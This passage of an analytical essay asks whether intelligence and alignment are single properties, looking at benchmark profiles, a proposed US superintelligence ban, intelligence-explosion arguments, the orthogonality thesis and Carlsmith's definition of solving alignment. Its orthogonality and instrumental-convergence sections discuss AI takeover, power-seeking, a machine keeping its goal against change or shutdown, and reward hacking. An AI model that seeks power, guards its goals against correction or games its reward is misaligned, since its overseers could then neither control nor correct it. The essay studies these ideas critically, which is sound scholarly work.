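Many researchers already use "preference alignment" in another sense, for training a model on people's ratings of its answers, where the preferences belong to the raters and not to the model. Jha and colleagues mention other qualified terms: "thick", "socioaffective" and "decolonial" alignment, which they consider kinds of social judiciousness, and "collective" and "bidirectional" alignment, which may not fit any of their three concepts. A reader cannot tell from these labels what should agree with what. Writing that "the agent's purchases stay within the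 owner's written limits" is clumsier but more informative.

The missing details can matter in law. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and requires suitable methods for evaluating models. As Jha and colleagues point out, the Act does not distinguish between the concepts of alignment, so it gives auditors little guidance on what to test for.

Reporting results separately for each target would help more than adding new adjectives. In the vending-machine test of Claude Opus 5, for example, separate figures for the owner, the customers and the rival businesses show who gained and who lost. Reports could also add headings based on LaCroix's axes, such as whether the owner could check what the agent did.

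Separate reports could also reveal side effects. Jha and colleagues consider efforts to reduce how often models flatter users. A developer might give a model better access to the facts so it can contradict a user who is wrong. But the model might also learn more about its own situation, and the developer would gain power to override what users believe. A report that gave only the rate of flattery would miss both effects.

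### A law drafted as a list

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, which has not become law. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and also any system capable of disempowering humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". The difference matters because a system that only matches people would usually count as AGI rather than superintelligence.

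The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article critical of the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: the capacities to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions.

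Because one trait is enough, a court would not have to weigh weapons design against deception or decide how intelligent a system is overall, but it would still have to decide when a system has a trait. Nearly any chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to play a liar, so the deception trait, read literally, could cover ordinary products. Reason makes a similar point about automated research. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that current models could already "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would ban systems now in use. But Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, Roll Call reported.

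The bill's list of precursors does not fully replace the term "superintelligence" either. The bill defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, so the reason for including a trait still depends on the term the list was supposed to make precise. A legislator worried about weapons could ban help with weapons directly, whether or not it leads to superintelligence.

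### Splitting the parts again

Dividing intelligence into ten abilities leaves open whether each ability is a single property. In Hendrycks and colleagues' results, GPT-5 scored unevenly within some of the ten. Under hearing, it got full marks for transcribing speech but none for phonetic coding, which includes noticing whether two invented words rhyme. Under speed, it got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for the other seven tasks, such as reacting to a signal.

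*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) likewise replaces the single term "agent" with five dimensions, one of which is interaction with an environment. That dimension has six components, including navigation. The paper then describes six types of navigation, such as finding a given location and finding a given kind of object. We could divide these types further, for example by separating finding sofas from finding keys.

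A list can be useful even if its parts can be divided further, so this regress is not a serious problem. Chemists can usually just write "uranium", even though natural uranium is mostly uranium-238 with a little uranium-235, because the two behave almost identically in chemical reactions. An engineer designing a reactor has to distinguish them, because uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction much more easily. Similarly, we should divide an ability when the systems we are comparing can be good at one part and bad at another, and the difference affects what we want to know. A company that makes software for teaching children to read has to consider rhyme, which a company that only needs transcripts can ignore.

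The regress shows that "vision" and "hearing" are mostly useful summaries too, and that a profile doesn't identify the mind's ultimate components any more than a chemist's label identifies those of matter. But this doesn't justify returning to a single total, because the total combines all the same parts and more.

### Weights return with decisions

If two AI models each lead on some of the abilities a hospital needs, the hospital still has to decide how much each ability matters to choose between their profiles, as with systems A and B earlier. Scoring a single ability can also require weights. Lassiter and Bent describe an index of how well agents use tools, which gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool. This choice of points makes ignoring two better tools count the same as misusing one. Burnell and colleagues likewise acknowledge that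 there are many ways to calculate the score for each faculty.

Many decisions need minimum standards more than weights. The hospital might reject any model that transcribes less than 98% of drug names correctly, however good it is at mathematics. The proposed ban on superintelligence does the opposite, excluding any system that has even one listed trait. Neither rule lets a strength make up for a weakness. But minimum standards also require judgment, since a model that gets 97.9% is hardly worse than one that gets 98%, and several models may pass.

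If the hospital then has to compare the remaining models, a profile still lets it choose weights that suit its patients, explain them, and change them when its needs change. With only a total, it would have to accept weights somebody else chose for another purpose, and it could not recover the separate scores to apply its own.

### When a total predicts better

The third objection to long lists is that they can be worse at prediction. In Zhu's study, a model's average on some benchmarks was a good guide to its score on another. Someone who had 40 separate scores and didn't combine them would have no prediction for a new task. Individual scores are also noisier than averages. If each of ten scores has an independent random error of about 5 points, their average has an error of about 1.6 points (5/√10).

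In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed reporting a separate score for an ability only if it predicts true ability better than the total score does. A model's true ability at vision, for example, is the score it would average over endless versions of a vision test. Suppose a short vision test has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variance in its scores reflects true differences between models and the rest is error. If models' total scores correlate at 0.85 with their true ability at vision, the total explains 0.85², or about 72%, of the variance in that ability. The total is then a better guide to vision than the vision score, which explains only 60%. A vision test six times as long would have a reliability of 0.9, and its score would be the better guide.

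A profile is therefore better than a total when its parts are reliable and distinct enough to add information. Often the best prediction uses both, moving a noisy separate score part of the way towards the value we would expect from the total. But this adjustment can be badly wrong for an unusual system. In a group of models where memory and mathematics scores are usually correlated, it would give GPT-5 a memory storage score above zero, even though GPT-5 had no ability to store memories. We don't yet know which correlations will hold for a new kind of system, so we should give the separate scores more weight until we do.

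A profile is also better when one failure could ruin the result, even if the scores are highly correlated. Someone choosing an agent to manage a bank account needs to know whether it ever sends money without permission, because a high average score wouldn't make up for that failure.

Alignment scores should also be kept separate because a total lets users' satisfaction offset harm to other people, and better statistics cannot settle whether that is acceptable. The problem would remain even if chatbots that follow their users' instructions also usually protected other people, so that one total predicted both very well. If Grok scores highly for obeying its users and badly for protecting the people in their pictures, the total would still let the high score make up for the low one.

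## Which arguments about AI need a single property

Several well-known arguments about AI treat intelligence or alignment as one quantity. If the term covers several related properties, such an argument may fail, or it may work just as well once we name the property it depends on. We can find out by listing the argument's premises and checking which ones rely on a single property.

### The intelligence explosion

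In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought this would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition does not require a single scale, because a machine that beats everyone at everything ranks above them however the abilities are weighted, just as system C ranked above A and B. But a machine in the next generation could be better than its designer at designing machines and no better at anything else, so general intelligence explodes only if other abilities improve along with design.

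Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a more careful version of the argument:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

All three steps compare systems on a single scale, and the third also compares distances along it. Chalmers supports the third with the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation after us will be more than 100 times as intelligent as we are. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain will never exceed about 21%.

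Critics such as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that there is no single quantity to grow. Chalmers replies by restating the argument without intelligence. He needs only one capacity, G, that amplifies itself, and another, H, that we care about. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. Let G(*x*) be the programming ability of system *x*, and G′(*x*) the highest programming ability of any system that *x* could build. The argument then has three premises:

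- People can build a system that is better at programming than they are, so G′(us) > G(us).
- Among the systems that follow, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′.
- A high enough G brings any given level of H.

If all three are true, programming ability will explode and reasoning will follow, unless something such as a war or a ban stops the systems from building successors. The third premise still requires the two abilities to improve together, and AI might become much better at programming while remaining bad at counting eggs. Chalmers's partial answer is that a system that programs brilliantly does not have to see well if it can build another system that does.

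Alexander's "strength explosion", in which only a strong person can open a box of steroids, also does not need a single scale. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, he uses it to show that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. He adds that people have already gone through small intelligence explosions. For example, they became clever enough to invent writing, which then let them learn more from each other.

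However, one box gives only one boost. An explosion would need a row of boxes with tighter and tighter lids, each containing enough steroids for the person to open the next. The steroids would also have to improve the person's grip. If they strengthened only the legs, the person would be stronger overall but would never open the second box.

Even a specific capacity may not explode. In a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers describes a parody he heard from a teacher. A "superteacher" better than all existing teachers could train even better teachers, and so on, producing a "teaching explosion". Teaching is much more specific than Hanson's "betterness", but a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. The human brain also limits how far the process could go.

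### Can the growth continue?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, but doubts that it would keep growing so fast. Research usually becomes harder as people use up the easy ideas. For example, American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also slow a whole process. If nine tenths of a job becomes instantaneous but the rest takes as long as before, the job gets only ten times faster.

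These objections apply equally to programming ability, so Chalmers can't answer them by avoiding the word "intelligence". Thorstad also finds that the word causes confusion in Chalmers's defense of the proportionality thesis, which compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. The two differ in design ability, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" doesn't fix the example either, because Turing's machines probably had no design ability to amplify.

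Thorstad's argument about the rate of progress is weaker. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. Under the usual rating system, though, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. So when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

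Even if we could measure intelligence on a single scale, we might not be able to tell whether it grew exponentially. We can rank players by rating or by odds and get the same order, but the two measures give different rates of growth. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure. The restated argument avoids this problem if G has a natural unit, such as the number of days a system needs to finish a piece of research.

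A forecast can also rest on a specific capacity of this kind, such as the ability to replace the best human AI researchers. In Chalmers's terms, AI research is G and the other tasks we care about are H. A forecaster would need separate evidence to predict when AI will beat experts at those other tasks.

AI research takes several skills, including choosing experiments, writing code and interpreting results, and the job itself determines how much each one matters. If a model that writes excellent code but chooses useless experiments replaces human researchers, research will slow down, and we can observe this without deciding how to weight the skills. But an early increase in speed doesn't show that the increases will continue, which is also Thorstad's objection to relying on Turing.

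The restated argument for an intelligence explosion therefore does not depend on intelligence being a single property. It may still be wrong about how long growth would last or which abilities would follow.

### Any intelligence with any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In his best-known example, a superintelligence wants only to maximize the number of paperclips, so it turns everything into paperclips, including people. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for AI risk like this:

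1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

One objection is that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. "Superintelligent" refers to general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If these are different properties, the conclusion does not follow.

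Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not help the argument. If we mean general intelligence, the machine should be able to reflect on its goals, as people do, and might decide that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. If we mean only instrumental intelligence, the machine may be no threat. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts would not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

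Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could reflect on its goal but would judge any change by the goal it already had. A paperclip maximizer that considered protecting ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would nearly always keep its current goal. Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful AI offers to create and maintain a mountain of paperclips if the machine changes its goal, and threatens to destroy the machine if it refuses. The machine would agree because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips. Instrumental intelligence would therefore be enough for both premises.

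Häggström admits that this reply fails if three disputed claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent machine could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. Even then, people might not be safe. If morality were only about maximizing pleasure, the machine might replace us with something that could feel more pleasure.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung questions whether moral knowledge would change a machine's behaviour. A machine might write excellent ethics papers without caring about their conclusions. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. But if a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, these philosophers would conclude only that its judgement had not been sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting".

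Neither reply depends on intelligence being a single scale. Häggström calls intelligence multidimensional and says that increasing it means improving on at least one dimension without getting worse on any other, which is the same partial ranking as before. We can restate the orthogonality thesis as the claim that more or less any profile of abilities could be combined with more or less any final goal.

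*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. If we also required an intelligent machine to act on its conclusions, the orthogonality thesis would be false by definition. A paperclip maximizer would then count as less intelligent, but it would be no worse at making paperclips.

### From possible to likely

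The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that bad goals and great ability can go together, not that they usually will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against inferring the second claim from the first. Petrova and Burden's finding that more capable models tended to behave better is compatible with the thesis, but it is relevant to how often we should expect a capable model to behave badly.

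*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a stronger objection, calling the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because the scenario separates intelligence from values. What an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But a tiger's needs shape what it learns without making it care about people, so intelligent machines need not be benevolent even if intelligence and values are linked.

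Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to pursue nearly any reward. Some game-playing programs have become very good at collecting points by moving in circles instead of playing the game properly. He leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks from such an arbitrary reward. If it could not, a system with broad abilities could not have just any goal.

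The argument for AI risk also needs a reason to expect a machine with unusual goals to seek control. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for most final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general formalization of this claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of the claim do not establish a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk.

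The orthogonality thesis therefore needs no change if we read it as a claim about what is possible. We can keep the argument for AI risk if we replace "superintelligent" with the specific abilities a machine would need to overpower people, such as hacking and planning. Dung thinks superiority in some strategically important domains might be enough. Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage. This version of the argument avoids the shift in meaning, but by itself it shows only that such a machine is possible.

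### Solving alignment

People who talk about "solving alignment" often seem to reason as follows:

1. Alignment is a property that an AI system can have.
2. Researchers can discover how to give systems this property.
3. When they do, they will have solved alignment for good.

Critics call this a category mistake. They say the first step wrongly assumes that alignment has a single target, and the last wrongly assumes that alignment needs no upkeep.

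The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, gives a definition that avoids both assumptions. It has four conditions:

- Safety: people avoid a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
- Benefits: people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which might include curing diseases and ending poverty.
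- Creation: people build superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: people become able to use the agents' main beneficial abilities safely.

These conditions describe a result, not a property of the agents. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth. NASA could tell whether it had succeeded without assuming that a good rocket and a good spacesuit shared a property. Similarly, developers might prevent a loss of control partly by changing what agents want and partly by restricting what they can do. Carlsmith does not require the agents to have perfect motives.

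A solution has to meet all four conditions, so people can decide whether the problem has been solved without weighing safety against benefits. But the claim that alignment is "half solved" has no clear meaning under this definition, because it would require a scale. Carlsmith instead gives separate names to other ways of staying safe. People "avoid" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, though they might still get many of the benefits from narrower AI. They "handle" it if they build the agents but cannot safely use the agents' main abilities, perhaps because they can trust the agents only with mathematics.

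Under this definition, a solution for one generation of systems also need not work for the next, and Carlsmith thinks people should get help from the first superintelligent systems in making later ones safe. He allows that someone could solve the problem shortly before a disaster caused, for instance, by a less careful developer's AI that had already escaped. This is a strange use of "solve", since we would not normally call a problem solved when the disaster we feared was about to happen.

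Carlsmith's definition largely leaves out whom AI should be aligned with. A totalitarian government could use superintelligent AI to oppress its citizens and still have solved the problem in his sense, because "access" to the benefits requires only that some people could obtain them. His definition therefore covers most of takeover avoidance but little of social judiciousness. He also measures elicitation by what an AI would achieve if it were "trying its best", so his definition is subject to some of the same difficulty in saying when a machine is trying.

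Talk of solving alignment makes sense if it means meeting a list of conditions, but not if it means finding one permanent property that makes AI good for everyone. Even then, people who care about different harms will want different lists.

### Has AGI arrived?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent, according to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article in *Scientific American*. An announcement that AGI has arrived depends on an argument like this:

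1. Any system that meets a certain standard is an AGI.
2. Our new model meets that standard.
3. Therefore, AGI has arrived.

If the company doesn't state its standard for AGI, it assumes that AGI is a recognizable point on a single scale, even though experts who know the same facts about current models disagree about whether those models have reached it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued this in 2023. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies adopted the term, thinks current systems do not qualify. He says a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, found that Astra did his work faster but did nothing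 he could not have done himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

| Standard for AGI | Relevant fact about GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | It solves mathematics problems, answers questions about pictures and carries out hacking exercises | AGI, like earlier language models |
| Learns better than people from less text | It learned from far more text than anyone could read | Not AGI |
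| Has a creative spark | Goertzel found it faster than he was but not more creative | Not AGI |
| Matches ordinary adults at every ordinary mental task | It often miscounts objects in pictures | Not AGI |

Another test score would not settle this disagreement. Agüera y Arcas can accept that the model counts badly, because a general system need not be good at everything it attempts. A high mathematics score doesn't show how efficiently the model learned, so Bach can agree that it is excellent at mathematics and still object. A new discovery might change Goertzel's judgement about creativity, but it would not affect Bach's objection.

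Agüera y Arcas gives a reason to think that many abilities have something in common. Predicting the next word requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so he calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a broader capacity. Brain damage can destroy a person's ability to use language while sparing mathematics and chess, but he thinks that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models.

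GPT-6 Astra's counting errors are evidence that a model can master language without gaining every other ability. Agüera y Arcas points out that models can use other programs to make up for their weaknesses, much as Claude Fable 5 improved at visual tasks when it could run its own code. But the broader ability then belongs to the model together with its tools, and anyone announcing that ability should specify the tools.

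Musser also distinguishes how general a system is from how intelligent it is, because the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A standard for AGI therefore needs to specify how well a system must perform as well as the range of tasks. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", so even people who agreed on the range could reasonably choose different levels of performance.

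An announcement that AGI has arrived fails unless it states a standard for AGI, and then it can be true only by that standard. Suppose two companies agree that their contract will end when AGI arrives. They could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree by years about when the contract ends. They would do better to name a test in advance, such as whether the model can do a particular job for six months without human help.
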